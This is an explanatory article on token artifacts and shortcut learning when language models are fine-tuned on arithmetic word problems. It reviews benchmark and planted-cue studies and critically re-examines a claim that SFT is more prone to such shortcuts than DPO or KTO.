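# Token artifacts and shortcut learning in supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic tasks

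## What are supervised fine-tuning, shortcuts and token artifacts?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model to a task by training it to reproduce example answers. The model has already learned from a large body of general text, and SFT continues its training on a smaller set of prompts and answers. For arithmetic, these are usually word problems with worked solutions, and the aim is a model that can do the calculations. But worked solutions also contain other regularities. Their writers favour certain words, and the answers may cluster in a narrow range. A model that learns such a regularity will reproduce the training solutions more accurately whether or not it has learned any arithmetic. Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. A token artifact is a misleading regularity in particular words or digits.

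Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, concluded that SFT "can succumb to token artifacts in math settings" more readily than two other training methods. The models they tested had 3 to 70 billion parameters and are much less capable than current systems. Judging their claim requires knowing what SFT rewards and what the other two methods use that SFT does not.

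### GSM8K and worked solutions

Most of the experiments use GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). About 7,500 of the problems are for training and the rest are for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. People wrote the problems and solutions, with instructions to explain their work in their own style. The designers also tried to avoid problems built from a common template, so experimenters who want a crude artifact in GSM8K have to add it themselves.

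*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one of the shorter training problems: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many did she sell altogether? The solution halves 48 to get 24, adds 48 and 24, and ends with 72.

Those intermediate steps are called a chain of thought (CoT). Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out the steps first, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer directly.

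### Tokens and the SFT loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single digits or groups of digits. Models split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that the number 100 takes one token in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which add a space token before the digits.

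*IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The number's length therefore determines which token contains the units digit.

Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. SFT looks up the probability of the token that does come next in the example answer and adjusts the model to raise it. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity to minimise is

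loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over every position t in the answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give this form in their survey of the field, averaged over all the training examples. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and the less likely the model thinks the correct token, the more it adds.

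If the whole answer to Natalia's problem is "48 + 24 = 72", it is five tokens long in a model with Llama 3's number tokens, ignoring spaces. The probabilities here are invented.

| Correct token | What the model receives before it | Probability | −log (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | the question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| + | the question, 48 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 24 | the question, 48 + | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| = | the question, 48 + 24 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
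| 72 | the question, 48 + 24 = | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, 3.27. The five probabilities multiply to 0.038, which is the chance that the model writes exactly this answer, and the negative logarithm of 0.038 is 3.27.

The token that matters, 72, has no special weight in the sum. Raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers the loss by 0.69, and so does raising the probability of 48 from 0.50 to 1, although 48 only needs to be copied from the question.

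The second column of the table shows teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. Suppose the model had given 48 the highest probability as the third token because it had missed the word "half". Training would still supply 24 as that token, and the model would next have to predict the sum of 48 and 24. In use there is no reference answer, so the model has to continue from whatever it has written. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, stress the difference between these two situations. An error rate of 1% per token looks small in training, but it gives an 86% chance of at least one mistake when the model generates 200 tokens on its own. They also argue that teacher forcing can itself cause shortcut learning, though Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found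 that this could be avoided on the same test task.

Anything that helps a model predict the next token lowers the loss, and whether the calculation is the easiest such thing to learn depends on the data. Yu and colleagues write that when the answers contain long chains of thought, minimising the loss forces a model to learn real problem-solving mechanics and keeps it from exploiting surface correlations, but the formula does not guarantee this.

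### Methods that also use wrong answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains a model on prompts that each come with a preferred and a dispreferred response. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The update is larger when the model, compared with its starting point, favours the dispreferred response.

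Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single responses, each labeled desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). Splitting each pair in a DPO dataset gives two responses that can serve as KTO data.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that needs no example solutions. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, each answer receives a reward, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In arithmetic, the reward can be a simple check of the final number.

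SFT, by contrast, uses only the accepted answer. On Natalia's problem, it trains on the solution that ends in 72. A DPO or KTO run might also include a solution that adds 48 to 48 and ends in 96, labeled as worse. SFT only raises the probability of 72, which lowers that of every other token, including 96, because probabilities must sum to one.

### One training set, three terms

Suppose every correct solution in a training set contains the word "number". The correlation between the word and correctness is spurious because the word doesn't make a solution correct. If a solution adds 48 and 24 to get 72, the answer is still right after the word is deleted. The correlation is also a token artifact because it involves a particular token. A model could learn a shortcut from it, the rule that a solution containing "number" is a good one.

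Or suppose every answer in the training data lies between 1 and 5. The model can then use the shortcut of answering with a small digit, even if all the training answers are correct. Shuieh and colleagues built data of both kinds, and one of their questions asks for 20 divided by 20 so that the answer falls in this range.

These two cues would affect SFT differently. A model can write "number" and still calculate correctly, so the word does harm only if it displaces something else. The narrow range affects the answer itself. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a loss of 6.91 at the answer token. Spreading it evenly over 1 to 5 would reduce the loss to 1.61 without any arithmetic, but the guesses would be right only one time in five, and never on Natalia's problem, because its answer is outside that range.

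In the preference data of Shuieh and colleagues, rejected solutions never contain the word "number". The word therefore perfectly separates good solutions from bad ones, and a model could satisfy DPO's objective by attending to it alone. SFT has no rejected solutions, so it offers no such contrast. They nevertheless concluded that SFT was more exposed to shortcut learning on arithmetic, although the set-up alone might suggest that preference training would be.

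These terms are less settled than their definitions suggest. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) criticizes researchers for often leaving "spurious correlation" undefined and lists several competing senses. The strictest comes from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which holds that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task and counts any statistically detectable departure from that as an artifact. The paper also explains how artifacts arise. In a two-label task where a word should predict nothing, each label should have probability 0.5 given the word. If the people writing the data discard a fraction r of the cases where the word appears with one label, the probability of the other label rises to 1/(2 − r), which is 0.67 when r is one half. Collecting more data from the same writers would only make the estimate of 0.67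 more precise.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that almost every word correlates with labels to some degree, so deciding which correlations are a real threat requires knowledge of the subject. In arithmetic, for example, the word "number" clearly has no bearing on a sum, but "altogether" in a question is harder to classify because it often signals addition and sometimes misleads.

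### Other things that go by "contamination"

Spurious contamination is the presence of a spurious pattern in some share of the training examples. It is easy to confuse with corrupted solutions, which contain a wrong step or a wrong final answer. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, show the difference on a GSM8K problem about a class in which two-thirds of the students have brown eyes. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12, then takes 12 × 3/2 and reaches 18 students. Their program corrupts it in six ways:

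- a false product (6 × 2 = 10.41722), ending in 15.626
- a number from nowhere (8 in place of 6), ending in 24
- a wrong operator (multiplying by 2 where the solution divides), ending in 72
- a number from the wrong place (2 in place of 12), ending in 3
- a superfluous step (an extra × 6), ending in 108
- a missing step (no division by 2), ending in 36

Checking the final answers would eliminate all six, but it would keep every solution in a set contaminated with "number" because those solutions are correct.

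Leaked test questions are a separate problem, and "contamination" in research papers often means this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test items, both questions and answers, without having them in its input. Its score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 when the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong. That drop overstates how much the leak helped. The model answered about 86% of the remaining items correctly (17.21 of a possible 19.9 points), so it may well have been able to solve many of the leaked problems anyway.

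The effect of a leak is clearer in much smaller models. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text that included copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, but fell to the level of uncontaminated models when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. A leak lets a model recall particular test items, whereas a spurious pattern gives it a rule it can apply to questions it has never seen.

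To plant a trigger, or backdoor, someone deliberately adds training examples that pair an unusual phrase with a chosen behaviour, so that the phrase will set off the behaviour later. Outside the laboratory, spurious contamination can arise unintentionally from an annotator's habits or the way someone filtered the data.

### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

The usual way to check a trained model is to test it on a random portion of the data held back from training. This test is in-distribution, meaning that its items resemble the training data in every respect, including misleading ones. If all the training answers lie between 1 and 5, so do all the test answers, and answering with a small digit helps the model as much on the test as it did in training.

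*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on both the training items and held-back items of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. A rule that fits the training items but fails on held-back items of the same kind is ordinary overfitting. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have separated the original pictures equally well, since the moons were smaller. People assume that shape is the intended rule, but the training pictures give no reason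 to prefer it over the other two.

Exposing a shortcut therefore requires an out-of-distribution test, which differs from the training data in a specified way. Natalia's problem can test for reliance on the narrow range because its answer, 72, is above that range. However, a low score on such problems could have another explanation, since sums with larger answers may be harder. A better comparison uses problems where the cue no longer predicts the answer but the arithmetic is equally difficult.

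## How have shortcuts been documented in other studies?

Researchers have documented shortcuts in animals as well as in machines. In a 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze by the smell of the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be distinguishing small differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

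Neural networks have also learned shortcuts from X-rays. One network detected pneumonia well in scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace such failures to two causes. First, a feature in the data may coincide with a category, as when nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass. Second, a model that only has to tell categories apart can use any feature that does so, without learning the other features that define a cow.

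In text tasks, researchers have looked for shortcuts by removing part of the input, writing questions on which a suspected shortcut fails, altering familiar problems, and planting a cue in the training data.

### Answering with part of the input missing

If a model can answer correctly without information that the task requires, the data must contain some other cue to the answer. The best-known case comes from natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral), so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label.

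Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of the test items correctly in one large dataset, SNLI, and 53.9% in another, MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct about 35% of the time.

The cause was how people had written the items. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Many contradicted the premise by adding a word such as "no" or "nobody". For an entailed hypothesis they often chose a more general word, such as "animal" for a dog, and for a neutral one they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". The example in SNLI's instructions used both a more general word and an added purpose, so it may have given the workers the idea. These habits didn't make any item wrong. Even the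 most predictive words were fairly rare, and the classifier's score came from many small habits combined.

Gururangan and colleagues then used the classifier to sort SNLI's test items into easy ones, which it had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabeled. A leading model of the time, trained on both sentences as usual, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because an item with an obvious negation may also be easier for a model that does compare the two sentences.

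Recent studies still find artifacts in natural language inference data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artifacts in items written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's items did much better on another's than on the crowd-written SNLI, which suggests that language models share artifacts of their own.

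Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, tested whether models need the question to solve arithmetic word problems. Each problem consists of a body, which describes a situation, and a question. They trained three models on complete problems and removed the questions only for the test. The best model still answered 77.7% of the problems correctly in the MAWPS dataset and 64.4% in ASDiv-A, compared with 88.7% and 82.2% when the questions were included.

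An example from Patel and colleagues shows how a model can answer a word problem without using the question. Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5, and Jack gave 3 pens to Mary. The question could be how many pens Jack has now (5) or how many Mary has (8). If training problems of this kind nearly always ask about the giver, a model can subtract without using the question. The classifier of Gururangan and colleagues had only artifacts to rely on. Patel's models had the question throughout training and still learned to answer without it much of the time, so this result is evidence about the models as well as the data.

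Patel and colleagues also built a model that had no information about word order. It solved 77.9% of MAWPS and 51.2% of ASDiv-A, usually by giving all its weight to a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The model gave all its weight to "every" and correctly multiplied. When the researchers changed the problem to say that John delivered 24 letters in all and to ask how many houses he visited, the model still relied on "every" and multiplied 3 by 24 instead of dividing. The link between "every" and multiplication is a token artifact that nobody planted in the data. The researchers conclude only that a model this crude can score well on these datasets, and they don't claim that the stronger models work this way.

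### Questions on which the shortcut fails

A more direct approach is to name the suspected shortcut and write questions on which it gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses this approach to test whether language inference models label a pair of sentences as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words.

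In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, and only 261 contradicted it. A model that followed the rule would therefore do well in training. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new items, known as HANS, to test the rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules gave the right answer on half of the items.

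Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always correct when the shortcut rules gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

A score that far below chance is hard to explain by difficulty alone, which would produce mistakes in both directions. These models made nearly all their mistakes in the direction that the rules predict. McCoy and colleagues also gave some of the items to people. Crowd workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on ordinary MultiNLI items in another study, so HANS was harder. But the workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

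Most of the models did very well on HANS after the researchers added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%. The original data had contained too little evidence against the rule. In a further test, BERT's additional training included passive sentences that were not entailed but none that were. BERT then scored 0% on entailed passive sentences, so it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

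Patel and colleagues built SVAMP, a comparable set for arithmetic. They wrote 1,000 variations of 100 problems from ASDiv-A by changing the question, adding information or reordering the text. No problem needed more than two operations. Their best model scored 43.8%, and adding some of the variations to the training data raised the best score to only about 65%.

SVAMP doesn't target one rule, so a wrong answer could come from a misleading word, from copying a number out of the question or from confusion. Some of the drop was also due to the amount of information in the problems. On problems with two numbers, the model scored 93.3% in ASDiv-A and 78.3% in SVAMP, while on problems with three numbers it scored 59.0% and 25.4%. These were small, older models that produced an equation directly, with no chain of thought.

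### Changing familiar mathematics problems

Language models soon scored much higher than this on grade-school problems, but it was unclear whether they had learned to do the arithmetic or had only learned the test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. A template of Natalia's problem would keep the story but replace her name and the number 48 with variables. They generated 50 new versions of each question and tested 25 models on them. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

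In one problem of this last type, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two more conditions (%) | Irrelevant statement (%) |
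|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered the small models' accuracy by several points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing. The irrelevant statement lowered every model's accuracy, and showing the models eight worked examples of the same question without that statement generally didn't restore it. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. A narrower explanation fits the kiwi problem just as well. If nearly every number in the training problems belongs in the calculation, a model can usually get the right answer by using every number, but this rule fails when the added statement contains a number that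 doesn't belong.

They also ran a small experiment in which they fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one additional condition. The model improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two additional conditions.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changes the method that a problem requires. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH competition dataset. Twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each, with as few edits as possible. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one.

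In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three are sitting next to one another is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a fixed order, and the first and second presenters must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which lowers the chance to 1/36. In some attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed this condition, treated the problem as the original one and answered 1/12.

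The simple versions made little difference to the best models' scores. o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier set of altered MATH problems had cut scores by 58% to 80% in relative terms, when GPT-4 was the best model tested, and they take the smaller drops as a sign of progress. Current systems are several generations newer, so these scores don't describe their performance.

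Small models have remained sensitive to the surface of a problem for longer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changed the names in problems or wrote "$5" as "5 dollars". Of the three models it tested, Mistral-7B, from 2023, had the highest rate of changed answers, at 45.1%. In all three, changing the number format did more harm than changing the names.

### Are the changed problems just harder?

A model may do worse on a changed problem because the problem takes more work or because its wording is unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues themselves say that the hard versions in MATH-Perturb are more difficult, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) agrees. The 16-point drop for o1-mini therefore can't be read as the share of its answers that came from memorised methods.

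Huang and colleagues have better evidence than the drop. They read 20 wrong solutions and estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These estimates rest on small samples and on judgement. A further experiment kept the difficulty constant by giving each model the same hard problem with and without the original problem and its solution as an example. The example helped with many problems, but it also led models to fail others that they had solved without it, and greater difficulty cannot explain those failures. For most models the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a gain of less than 5%.

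Some of the original problems came from MATH's training set and others from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the originals from the training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On the simple versions, it solved 7.3% of the problems based on the training set and 7.8% of those based on the test set. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the details changed. If the changes had made the problems harder in general, its score on the test problems should have fallen too.

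The numbers in GSM-Symbolic are slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions. Its individual calculations were right 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8.

But the drop may be partly chance. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues' test treats the original score as exact. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected to this in 2025, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. They reply that a model that understands a question should still solve it when a name changes, and that Gemma2-9b doesn't always do so. This argument depends on comparing each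 question with its own variant and avoids the problem of larger numbers.

The benchmark *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) controls for difficulty more tightly by matching items on template and number of digits. One item might ask for 98 × 14, which is easy to work out as (100 − 2) × 14, and its control for 73 × 14, which has no such trick. The paper calls the trick a shortcut, but it is a valid method and does harm only where it doesn't apply. A prompt that encouraged five models to use mathematical intuition raised accuracy by up to 15% on items with a trick and lowered it by up to 12% on the controls. The control items were the same with and without this encouragement, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

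### Planting a cue in the training data

The cleanest way to rule out difficulty as an explanation is to train one model on the original data and another on data with a planted cue, then give both the same questions.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to COCONUT (chain of continuous thought), a method that trains a model to feed its internal states back in as input instead of writing out its intermediate steps. They wanted to know whether those states carry real reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after altering the options so that C was correct about 75% of the time. In the test, the correct answers were spread evenly across the options.

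About 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the unaltered questions. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the remaining options, 25% would be C. Overall accuracy was only slightly lower than without the planted cue, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem. This pattern would be expected if the model answered from knowledge when it could and otherwise chose the letter that was usually right.

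The effect was much larger in a second experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and put a passage full of hints about the correct answer before each question. Accuracy was close to 100% when the test questions also had such a passage, but fell to 13% with no passage and to almost zero when the passage hinted at a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

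Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the hidden reasoning steps. In the first round of training, when the model still wrote out its steps, it followed misleading passages about 20% of the time. The rate rose to nearly 100% from the second round on, when hidden steps began to replace written ones. But by then the model had also trained more on the planted passages, so the timing doesn't show which change caused the rise. The comparison of training sets is sound evidence that the cue changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that written steps would have prevented the change.

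In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model relies on a spurious cue. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that the tag predicted the age group. They then added the tag to untagged images that the model had assigned to other groups. The "spurious score" is the share of these images that the model moved to the pre-puberty group. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1.

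Adebayo and colleagues knew which models relied on a planted cue, so they could test tools meant to reveal what a model bases its decisions on. In a study with 200 people, none of the tools helped participants find a cue they hadn't been told about. The researchers found the tools more useful for confirming a visible cue that the user already suspects.

### What each method can prove

If a model succeeds on partial inputs, this proves that the part it was given contains a cue. It proves that the model uses the cue on full inputs only if the model was trained on them, as in Patel's experiment. Failure on partial inputs proves very little, because a shortcut may depend on the missing part. For example, the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues tested depends on both sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis could never have found it.

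Questions on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer can show that a model's behaviour fits a particular rule, provided that the model also succeeds where the rule is right. They can't show that the model computes that rule, since other rules may give the same answers, and they give no information about shortcuts that nobody thought to test. Some experiments on arithmetic prompts make the match more precise by scoring each answer by the old rule as well as the new one.

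Researchers can alter mathematics problems to test whether a model's score carries over to similar problems. The results identify the cause of a difference in scores only if the difficulty stays the same, for example when the same problem is given with a second prompt or when the alteration does not affect the calculation.

Researchers can prove that a feature of the training data caused a behaviour only by planting that feature themselves. Shuieh and colleagues used this method to compare SFT with preference-based training. But the experimenter also chooses how strong the planted cue is. A model that learns to prefer answer C when C is right three times in four may not learn to prefer it when the imbalance is as small as an annotator's habits would produce.

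## Does spurious contamination make SFT fail at arithmetic?

Shuieh and colleagues added spurious cues to arithmetic training data and compared SFT with DPO and KTO. In most of their comparisons the SFT models scored more than 20 points lower, which they took as a sign that SFT is prone to token artifacts in mathematics. But SFT's accuracy did not fall when they raised the share of contaminated examples from 10% to 90%, and with one of the two cues it rose by about 10 points.

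If planted cues caused the low scores, adding more of them should normally lower the scores further. It didn't, so either a small number of cues had already done all the harm they could, or the low scores have a cause largely unrelated to the cues.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained three of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. All three were "instruct" versions, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The arithmetic problems came from GSM8K, most of which the models could solve before the experiment began. Other parts of the study used instructions with constraints and questions about documents.

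The first pattern was word inclusion. In the contaminated examples, only the accepted solutions contained the planted words "the", "number" and "in", and the arithmetic was unchanged.

The second pattern restricted answers to the range from 1 to 5, so the researchers had to change questions with larger answers. In the example with 20 divided by 20, they added an instruction to take the result and "divide it by 20.0". The decimal point suggests that a program inserted the number. The accepted solution is correct for the altered question. The rejected solution doesn't contain a mistake either, but it stops before giving the result.

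If many rejected solutions were unfinished like this one, a model trained with DPO or KTO could tell good solutions from bad by checking whether they were finished, without using the planted range or doing any arithmetic. An instruct model already finishes its solutions, so such examples would do little to change it.

### What happened to accuracy

These are the mean scores of the three models.

| Planted pattern | Method | 10% contaminated (%) | 90% contaminated (%) | Change (points) |
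|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word inclusion | SFT | 55.1 | 56.7 | +1.6 |
| Word inclusion | DPO | 77.5 | 78.1 | +0.6 |
| Word inclusion | KTO | 80.2 | 80.7 | +0.5 |
| Answers from 1 to 5 | SFT | 53.8 | 64.3 | +10.5 |
| Answers from 1 to 5 | DPO | 78.7 | 77.9 | −0.8 |
| Answers from 1 to 5 | KTO | 80.0 | 75.1 | −4.9 |

How much of this could be chance depends on the number of test problems, which Shuieh and colleagues don't give. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, according to *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024), but the individual models' arithmetic scores are all multiples of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 problems.

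On 500 problems, a model that gets 55% right has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The average of three such models has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 1.8, if all the errors are independent. They aren't quite independent because the models probably all answered the same problems, which would make the changes from 10% to 90% somewhat more reliable than this estimate. The estimate also leaves out variation between training runs, which would add to the uncertainty.

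By this measure, word inclusion had no detectable effect on any of the three methods. The gap of 21 to 25 points between SFT and the other two is far too large to be due to chance. SFT's gain with the restricted range is nearly six standard errors, so it's probably real, and KTO's loss is about three.

KTO's loss is the only clear case in the table of contamination doing harm, and KTO is one of the two methods that were supposed to be robust. A single drop of 5 points isn't much of a case against KTO, but it fits badly with the idea that SFT is the vulnerable method. (DPO can learn shortcuts of its own in other settings.)

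When the study used questions about documents and a spurious pattern based on omission, SFT's score fell from 46.5% at 10% contamination to 10.8% at 90%. So contamination can badly hurt SFT, and the study's design could detect it. SFT's arithmetic scores had no such fall. Yet Shuieh and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the two tasks, describing the preference-based methods as relatively robust in mathematics and SFT as stronger on complex tasks that depend on context. These descriptions fit how high the methods scored in arithmetic better than how their scores changed as contamination was added.

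### What SFT could learn from a planted word

Without rejected solutions to compare, SFT can learn only how often the planted word appears, not that it separates right from wrong.

Suppose the model has to decide once in each solution whether to write "number". If 10% of the training solutions contain the word and nothing in the question predicts which, the best the model can do is to give the word a probability of 0.1. Its average loss on this decision is then

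−(0.1 log 0.1 + 0.9 log 0.9) = 0.33

and at 90% contamination the loss is the same, with the two terms exchanged. From the point of view of SFT, neither training set is more contaminated than the other. One teaches the model to leave the word out nine times in ten, the other to put it in nine times in ten, and both habits are compatible with correct arithmetic. For DPO and KTO the two sets are very different, because at 90% the word marks the better response in nine times as many examples.

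Word inclusion therefore tests the preference-based methods but barely tests SFT. The words "the" and "in" make it an even weaker test of SFT, because most English solutions of any length already contain them, and planting "in" in a solution that already has it changes nothing. A flat SFT score is expected here and doesn't show whether SFT is robust to token artifacts.

### What SFT could learn from small answers

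The restricted range of answers is a more serious concern. A model that learned to prefer small numbers would get ordinary GSM8K problems wrong, and should do so more often after training on 90% small answers than on 10%. But SFT's accuracy was higher with 90% than with 10%.

The shortcut could still explain the higher score if many of the test answers also lay between 1 and 5. Shuieh and colleagues don't report how many did, so this remains possible, but a rough calculation limits how much random guessing among those numbers could have helped. At 10% contamination, the SFT models got 46.2% of the problems wrong. If every test answer had been between 1 and 5, and the models had replaced all their wrong answers with a random pick from those five numbers, they would have gained a fifth of 46.2%, or 9.2 points. The actual gain was 10.5 points, so random guessing can't account for all of it even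 under these generous assumptions, although a model could do better by favouring whichever of the five answers was most common.

A model might also learn a shortcut from the altered wording. When a question ends with an instruction to divide by an oddly specific number, the answer is likely to be small. The model could learn to give small answers only after such an instruction and treat ordinary questions as before. Even if it relied on this shortcut completely, a test made up of ordinary GSM8K questions would never trigger it.

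The altered problems have an extra step, so the gain may have come from training on longer solutions rather than from the narrow range. The planted division and the narrow range always occurred together, so their effects can't be separated.

### The missing baselines

Shuieh and colleagues compare 10% and 90% contamination, but they report no models trained on clean data and no scores from before training. We therefore cannot tell from the table whether SFT's 55% is a loss, how large any loss is, or whether the planted cues contributed to it.

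Meta's own figures give a rough idea of where the models started. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports GSM8K scores of 84.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.1% for the 70-billion one, and a model card in NVIDIA's *Model Information* adds 77.7% for the 3-billion one. The preference-trained models were 5 to 11 points below the 85.8% average of these three scores, and the SFT models were about 21 to 32 points below it.

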